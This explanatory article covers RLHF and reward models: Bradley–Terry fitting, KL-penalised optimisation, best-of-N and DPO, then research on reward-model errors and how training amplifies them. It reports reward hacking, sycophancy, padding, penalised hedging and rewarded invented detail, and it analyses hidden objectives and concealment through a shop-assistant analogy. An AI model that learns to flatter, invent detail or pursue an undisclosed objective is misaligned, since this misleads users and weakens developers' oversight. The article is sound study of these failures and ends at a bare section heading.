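# How Reward-Model Errors Can Give Language Models Hidden Objectives

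## Reward models and how they train a language model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. During training, a chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the scores are only estimates, the chatbot can also learn behaviour that nobody wanted but that happens to score well. For example, from late 2025 OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style, which also tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

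The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. RLHF bases that reward on human judgements because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a chatbot. People can usually pick the better of two answers, even if they cannot define a helpful one. An influential 2017 experiment applied the idea to Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

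### From raw text to comparisons

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

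Supervised finetuning (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token loss as before but counting only the answer's tokens. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. SFT is limited because it trains the model to imitate good answers but doesn't give it worse answers marked as worse.

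To provide training data for a reward model, people read several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Most developers then keep only which answer in each pair was preferred, not how strongly. Meta tried using the strength of preferences for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, when the gains had shrunk. In many popular open datasets, a strong language model picks the preferred answer instead of a person.

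### Fitting the reward model

To build the reward model, developers usually take the model that came out of SFT and give it a new final layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. They fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x,y) for the score. Then

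P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts a difference in scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. If y₁ scores 1 point more than y₂, the predicted probability that a person will choose y₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 points gives about 95%.

Fitting adjusts the network so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Developers normally go through the data only once, because a second pass tends to cause overfitting.

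The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. This ambiguity is harmless, but another is less so. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that collecting a larger sample does not settle which of them is right. If people in the data chose thorough answers, and those answers were also long, then a score for thoroughness and a score for length fit the data almost equally well. The two scores disagree only on answers that are long but empty, which a policy may well produce during training.

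### Optimising the policy

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable each answer would have been before training, which is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO, an algorithm used in much recent work, takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Because each score applies to a whole answer, a phrase that often appears in high-scoring answers can become more likely even if it didn't contribute to their scores.

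In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_x [ E_y [ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

Here E is the average over the training prompts x and the answers y that the policy π writes to them. The reward model gives each answer the score r(x,y). π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after SFT. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this drift, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to reach a higher score.

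This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because these products must still be divided by their sum over all answers, usually written Z(x), to make the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by combining the objective's two terms, which are both averages over the policy's answers, into the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns maximising this average into minimising the KL divergence between π and the reweighted distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the reweighted distribution is the optimum.

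If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 1 point more, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which is also the share of people the reward model predicts will prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor become e^10, about 22,000 to 1. A gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a predicted preference of just 52.5%, but it still gives odds of about 148 to 1 at β = 0.02, the value in one of the training runs that Lamparth and colleagues report. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. These figures describe the optimum, and a real run makes a limited number of updates and usually ends short of it. Some runs have no effective KL penalty, including those in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026).

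### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can also influence a language model's output without any retraining. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The reward model's mistakes therefore affect which answers users see. If a quirk that scores well appears in 1% of answers, a batch of 100 independent samples has a 63% chance of containing it. Developers can also finetune the language model on the top-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

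Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to show that if a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt term, because the formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. The result is a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The reward is now implicit, but the training still relies on the same kind of comparisons, with the same flaws. In the data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Lambert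 gives this pairing as an example of Delta Learning, the theory that the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters more to training than which models wrote them. But with such a pairing, any mannerism peculiar to the larger model also counts as preferred.

### Reward models among other graders in 2026

By 2026, the classic reward model is one of several kinds of grader, meaning anything that scores a model's output during training. Developers mostly use automatic tests where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. For other tasks, they increasingly use a language model as a judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes the largest departure from classic reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the models' developers stopped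 using scalar reward models and had the policy itself grade answers using rubrics, training it to judge answers as well as write them.

Other developers combine several kinds of grader. *GLM-5* (2026) uses fixed rules, reward models that output a score directly, and "generative" reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. Its developers found the direct scorers efficient and steady but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and the generative ones more robust but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, a generative model to compare open-ended answers with a fixed reference answer, and a judge with a rubric to mark research reports. It is not settled whether the newer graders judge better. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook reports that generative judges still tend to score lower than conventional reward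 models on benchmarks for evaluating reward models.

To compute a rubric score, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose and 3 for advice to see a doctor, and take off 4 for an invented source. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8, or 0.5. This is more transparent than a single number from a neural network, but it still depends on how the criteria are chosen and applied. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that existing methods often derive criteria by asking a language model what separates preferred answers from rejected ones, so their rubrics still depend on preference comparisons. The paper's own system writes its rubrics from the instruction alone.

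Plesner and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much a grader's mistakes matter. They trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a range of language models as judges. One judge cost about 99% less to run than the expensive reference judges, yet the policies trained with it scored within 1 to 3 points of the best result on average. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges fairly well (an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect), but policies trained with it as the judge scored below their untrained baseline. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore did not reliably predict the results of training against a judge. Language models also gave the final marks, and they could make some of the same errors as the judges used in training.

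### Habits, objectives and disclosure

All these graders supply a proxy reward, the score that training uses. The true reward is what the developers want, and nobody can compute it. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, define it by its result, poor performance on the true reward, and say it can produce needless length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Neither definition requires the policy to be cunning.

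Whether there is a purpose behind the behaviour is a separate question, as an example from retail shows. A chain of shops sends out mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and mark the service. One shop assistant gets better marks on days when she tells customers that they have chosen well, and after some months she says it to everybody. This is a habit, meaning a learned behaviour that appears in certain contexts, whether or not she knows what it is for. It is also undisclosed, since she never mentions it, perhaps because she has not noticed it.

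Her colleague compliments customers just as often, but he does it to get good marks from mystery shoppers. The two behave identically until something changes. Suppose head office announces that mystery shoppers will now reward speed and penalise chat. She keeps complimenting people, at least until the new marks wear the habit away, while he becomes brisk the same afternoon. He has an objective, in the sense used here, because his behaviour tracks an outcome across situations, including new ones. It is a hidden objective because he does not disclose it and his employer did not intend it; the chain wanted good service and used the marks as a stand-in. If the manager asks why he used to flatter customers and he says he admired their taste, knowing this is false, he is no longer just failing to disclose his aim but concealing it.

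A language model can easily be in the first assistant's position. If it mentions a goblin in an explanation of tax law without remarking on it, it has an undisclosed habit. Showing that it has a hidden objective would take different evidence, for instance that it stops mentioning goblins after reading that the grader now marks them down, and starts doing whatever the grader marks up instead. Concealment requires still more, because a model can only conceal what it can represent. If a model has no internal representation of why it writes "goblin" and explains the word as vivid style, its explanation is wrong, but it isn't hiding anything.

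## The errors reward models make

A reward-model error is a systematic mistake in which a reward model scores a feature of answers, such as bold type or agreement with the user, above or below its worth. Random mistakes alone would slow training down without teaching the policy any particular habit. Some systematic errors come from the people who compare the answers, and others were already in the language model that developers turned into the reward model.

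### Raters' own leanings

People tend to like being agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win comparisons, and that reward models often scored an agreeable answer above a correct one.

Raters also tend to prefer answers with bold type and lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers compared in about 50,000 human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, and lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers. When GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the gap in bold type was much wider, at 43% of winners and 17% of losers. Replacing human raters with a language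 model therefore does not remove this preference, and may strengthen it.

The instructions given to a rater may also matter. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, the judge first graded each answer separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The gap for bold type almost vanished in that dataset (3.2% against 2.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate grades kept the judge's attention on content, but the answers rarely used bold type, which left little room for a gap.

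### Features that accompany quality

Voters could have produced these counts without preferring bold type, because models that write better answers may also format them more heavily. In that case, the voters were rewarding the content. As with thoroughness and length, the reward model cannot learn from the comparisons whether content or formatting mattered.

The data alone cannot show whether a model will come to rely on such a coincidence. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (an odds ratio of 2.86), although a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything. They trained two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, then edited suspicious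 features out of the sentences while keeping the meaning. Nine of ten features drove BERT's predictions but only six drove RoBERTa's, so the two networks had learned different shortcuts from the same examples. These classifiers are not reward models, but reward models face the same ambiguity.

Very little data can bias a reward model towards a format. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, removed those that contained the format under study, and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list. It scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected with no preference. They then added training pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. Adding 0.14%, or around 100 pairs, raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding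 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of equivalent pairs for bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Each of these percentages is based on 200 test pairs, so chance could move it by up to 7 points either way. That makes the 57.5% hard to interpret, but the jumps are far too large to be noise. A better reason for caution is that the two answers in each planted pair differed only in format. In ordinary data, differences in format are mixed with differences in content, so 500 ordinary pairs would presumably have a much smaller effect.

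### Values inherited from the base model

If several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, which one training produces depends partly on the language model that the developers started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They used exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

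A follow-up test examined whether this result held more broadly. It used a word list from psychology that separates words about agency ("success", "skills") from words about communion ("friends", "relationships"), and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning that the averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation.

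The difference predates reward training. The formula behind DPO makes it possible to treat the gap between any two language models as a reward. With Gemma as the reference policy and Llama as the optimal one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward depends on the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

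½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma assigns to a token and q the probability that Llama assigns to it. Among some 85,500 tokens offered as the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came top. "Love" came second from bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they compared, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

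Finally, they trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. It took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

One-word answers differ greatly from the paragraphs that reward models normally score, although earlier experiments with answers of several tokens gave similar results. Ranking freedom above love may not be an error, since neither answer is wrong. But no rater asked for that ranking, and a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark results also gets the model's preferences.

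### When written principles fail

Developers who distrust raters' tastes can write down what they want and have a language model judge answers by those principles. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank candidate answers using the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy.

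To find out what those rankings rewarded, the researchers broke the constitution down into 329 behaviours that a grader could score separately. They used 89 of them, mostly those that varied among the answers, and fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each model's rankings. A positive weight means that answers with more of the behaviour tend to rank higher when the other scores are equal. A single answer that agrees with the user may be sincere, so to measure sycophancy the grader compared each answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scored how much the substance had changed.

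For Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so its rankings favoured sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Each model produced both the rankings and the behaviour scores, so a blind spot could have affected both. Still, the result shows that a clear written instruction does not guarantee a reward that follows it. In this design, developers can at least see the weight and change it by hand.

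### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers usually test for an error by making two versions of an answer that differ in one respect and comparing their scores. Looking inside the reward model is not yet a good substitute. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state, which can be split exactly into contributions from the network's components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calculated these contributions for two reward models on about 695 pairs of answers each. He then swapped components' activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how much each swap changed the score. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when swapped. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03 for one model and −0.26 for the other.

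Fein and colleagues ran the broadest set of controlled tests. They compared an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, with four newer ones, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the questions came from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, where the correct answer is clear. The table shows four of their measurements.

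| Reward model | Picks correct answer over wrong one: concise | The same: padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Variation with answer position (maths) | Backs the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 27.7 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 17.2 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 7.8 points | 23.7% |
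| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 10.8 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 7.6 points | 30.8% |

**Length.** A language model wrote one wrong and one correct solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then padded the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would pick the correct solution equally often in either form. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were concise, but picked the padded correct solution 84% of the time, so it was evidently rewarding length. The four newer models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues conclude that the developers of these models overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the familiar preference for long answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable,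 but this one was large enough to put wrong solutions ahead of correct ones. The penalty did not apply to length in general, since the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose somewhat with length on a broad benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.27), perhaps because longer answers there were often better.

**Expressed uncertainty.** Each answer appeared either plainly ("The answer is ...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). A sensible scorer would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. But hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Every reward model also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was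 stated plainly, except the Allen Institute model on one benchmark. A policy trained on such scores has no incentive to admit doubt, even when it should.

**Position.** The researchers moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions through positions A to D. Every model's accuracy varied with the position, with a standard deviation between 0.8 and 27.7 points depending on the model and benchmark. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other models favoured the first. Reward models rarely mark multiple-choice tests, so this may matter less in practice than the penalty on hedging. However, the effect also appeared when the options were listed in an ordinary sentence.

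**Model style.** A reward model might also favour text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated s_m(y|x), the average log-probability per byte that language model m gives to answer y, and subtracted the median for the other language models in a panel of ten:

Δs_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) − median of s_p(y|x) over the other models p.

A high value for Qwen, for example, means that the answer is more natural for Qwen than for the other models. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular combinations of reward model and language model. Squaring the higher figures suggests that style is associated with about 4% to 16% of the variation in how those reward models rank answers. The correlation probably comes from preference data full of text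 from a few model families, but the study did not test this by training on different data.

Formatting errors have changed between generations of reward models much as length errors have. Zhang and colleagues tested six open preference models, and five usually scored an answer higher when it had bold type. Other researchers had made one of the five by retraining an earlier model to remove several known errors, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84% during retraining.

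### Searching for unknown errors

All these tests require someone to think of the error first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose possible errors. They mainly tested Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based model in the last row of the table. It led a well-known benchmark for reward models at the time.

They define an error by two measurements. Take an attribute A, such as "contains extra spacing", and pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have it. The first measurement is the average difference in reward:

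R(A) = E[ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ].

The second, J(A), is how often a strong language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the version with A to be better. If R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half, the reward model favours A even though the judge considers it a defect.

1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share. Its instructions don't mention reward-model errors, so that it does not simply list the famous ones.
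2. For each suggestion, a rewriting model edits answers as lightly as possible to add or remove the attribute, and the researchers compute R(A) and J(A).
3. The suggestions with the best combination of high reward and low approval survive.
4. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the cycle repeats from the second step.
5. The finalists face new prompts and three different rewriting models, followed by strict significance tests and a check by hand.

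The search covered twenty topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. Ten of the candidates held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. It emerged on the topic of political opinions, where one of the sampled answers contained a typing error. The search first proposed "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. Next came repeated words, which lowered it further. Extra spaces between words then raised the reward by 0.91 points. This led to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 points in that round even though the judge almost never preferred them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 0.41 corresponds to a prediction that 60% of people would choose the oddly spaced version. The effect appeared on more than half of the conversational topics, but not on all.

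Rewarding invented detail is a more worrying error. For questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official without citing a source. The researchers then tested a broader attribute they wrote themselves, "specific hallucinated details". It raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the invented version, but the judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

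Some items on the list may not be real errors. One of the ten is a suggestion that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. The label "undesirable" depends on Claude's verdict and the researchers' own check. Some preferences also depend on the topic. Lists made almost no difference to the score on a broad mixture of prompts (0.02 points), but added 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide, where a list is often the right format.

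To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted errors of their own. They used one reward model as both scorer and judge. If an answer had a chosen feature, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", they added a fixed bonus to the scorer's output and subtracted it from the judge's. They also added random noise to both outputs to represent everything else that affects a score. They then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the planted feature. It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that the language model was partly listing whatever looked conspicuous in the answers. The feature's frequency mattered more. The search did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal, so this step would probably miss a quirk found in one answer in a hundred. Each data point comes from only ten trials, and seven successes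 out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed explanations more strictly. An explanation passed only if adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score. GPT-4o's explanations for a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B passed 38% of the time, and those of a language model trained specifically for the task passed about 45% of the time. From 50 pairs of answers, the researchers derived six candidate errors in the same reward model, including rewarding padding, prestigious vocabulary, needless repetition of the user's own details, and precise statements of uncertainty such as "80–90% confidence". The last seems to conflict with the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found. But the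 reward models differ, and so do the phrases, since a numerical range can sound expert in a way that "I'm not entirely sure" does not.

### Do current reward models favour sycophancy?

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model had gotten right unaided, adding a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time, and the researchers conclude that all five are sycophantic. When the suggestion was correct, accuracy should have stayed at 100%, but DeBERTa's fell to 60% and the smallest Skywork model's to 84%. Sycophancy cannot explain these drops, so extra text of any kind may also have disrupted these two models. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for the Allen Institute model, which favored the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was right and still did so 58% of the time when it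 was wrong.

The results of He and colleagues look milder. On the sycophancy items of a benchmark for reward hacking, three reward models were right 69%, 78% and 80% of the time before any correction. The most accurate one is from the same Skywork family as three of the models Fein and colleagues tested. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, even the direction of the effect depended on which language model did the ranking.

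A reward model can also penalise one kind of ingratiation and reward another. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B deducted about half a point from answers with affirmative openings. Yet when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, it gave higher scores to answers that praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism. A benchmark of factual questions would not detect that preference.

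The tests give partly different results because they measure different behaviour. Together, the results support the claim that sycophancy errors remain common in open reward models, but they don't support any single figure for the size of those errors. The results may not apply to the graders behind commercial chatbots, since all the reward models in these studies are open and of modest size. The quality of the evidence also varies. Fein and colleagues drew on more than 27,000 test questions before filtering, while the six errors in RM-Mistral-7B came from 50 pairs of answers. Nadaf's software includes a ready-made sycophancy test, but he describes its small default set of examples as "diagnostic, not statistical" and recommends that users supply their own.

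## How optimisation turns a scoring error into a habit

A reward model that overvalues flattery changes nothing until a developer trains a policy or selects answers with it. The size of the change then depends on how hard the training pushes. Suppose a language model opens 5% of its answers with a compliment to the user, and the reward model scores these answers 1 point higher than answers that are otherwise alike. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, so a score gap of δ leaves

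odds of flattery after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β).

A frequency of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. At β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4, and the frequency rises to 28%. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, about 55, and the frequency rises to 74%. The reward model's mistake is the same size in both cases. The table shows how the result also depends on the starting frequency, with δ = 1 throughout.

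| Frequency before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 2% |

### When a behaviour grows

Real flattering answers differ from plain ones in more than their opening. They may also be longer, warmer or less accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that allows for this. Let g(x,y) measure any behaviour in an answer y to a prompt x. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed and 0 if it does not. Then

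average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x).

The covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, runs over the starting model's own answers. Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which is always positive. A behaviour therefore becomes more common at the optimum exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward under the starting model. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so its formulas look different.)

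The proof starts with the optimal policy's average of g, which is the starting model's average of g · exp(r/β) divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the starting model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the starting model's average of g therefore gives the covariance of g and exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z(x).

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

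where p is the starting frequency, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. In the flattery example at β = 0.5, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives a rise of 23 percentage points, from 5% to 28%.

A behaviour that earns no reward itself can therefore become more common if it happens to appear in high-scoring answers. A reward model can also overvalue a feature without making it more common, if the answers that have the feature are bad enough in other ways.

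When optimisation is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly Cov(g, r)/β. For sycophancy, this means that only average scores matter, and sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections do. Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much more. Suppose 1% of corrections score 3, and agreement starts at 5%. Agreement rises to 10.7% at β = 1, but is only 7.2% at β = 0.5 and 0.2% at β = 0.25, where the few high-scoring corrections make up nearly all the output. Rare agreeing answers with extreme scores could likewise turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase. A developer who checks only average scores can therefore predict the effect of light training,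 but not necessarily that of heavy training.

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem:

change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). With N = 100, that probability is 37% for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.003% for one at the 90th, so a behaviour spreads if it is over-represented in the top few percent. Only the order of the scores counts, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect, unlike in reinforcement learning.

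The same formulas show that training makes sycophancy rarer if the reward model gives higher exponentiated scores to corrections than to sycophantic answers. An error of the same size on every answer also does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

Amplification also cannot occur when p is 0 or 1. Under light optimisation, it is negligible when p is close to either value, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Stronger optimisation can still make a rare behaviour common. In the table above, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% ends at 96% when β is 0.1, because m₁ is then thousands of times larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues argue that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, which is right for light optimisation but not in general.

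### The preferences that produce the gap

A reward that favours agreement can come from the raters' choices. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the comparisons that matter are those between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), then average over pairs to get B. If raters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections. When B is positive, light optimisation increases sycophancy.

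B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so harmful that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, because the one answer with a 1% chance of winning lowers the average log-odds more than the nine with a 60% chance raise it.

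Real preferences may also not fit any single score. In another of the paper's examples, raters prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The example also includes a fourth answer. B is 0.32, but the fitted reward model slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that if all the probabilities lie between c and 1 − c, the gap in average reward is still at least B − ε/(c(1 − c)), where ε is the reward model's average prediction error on mixed pairs. With an average error of 2 percentage points and c = 10%, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A consistent 56% preference for agreement would give a B above that threshold.

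When raters prefer agreement with a false statement, it may be because they find agreement kinder or because they hold the same false belief. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

### How often reward models favour agreement

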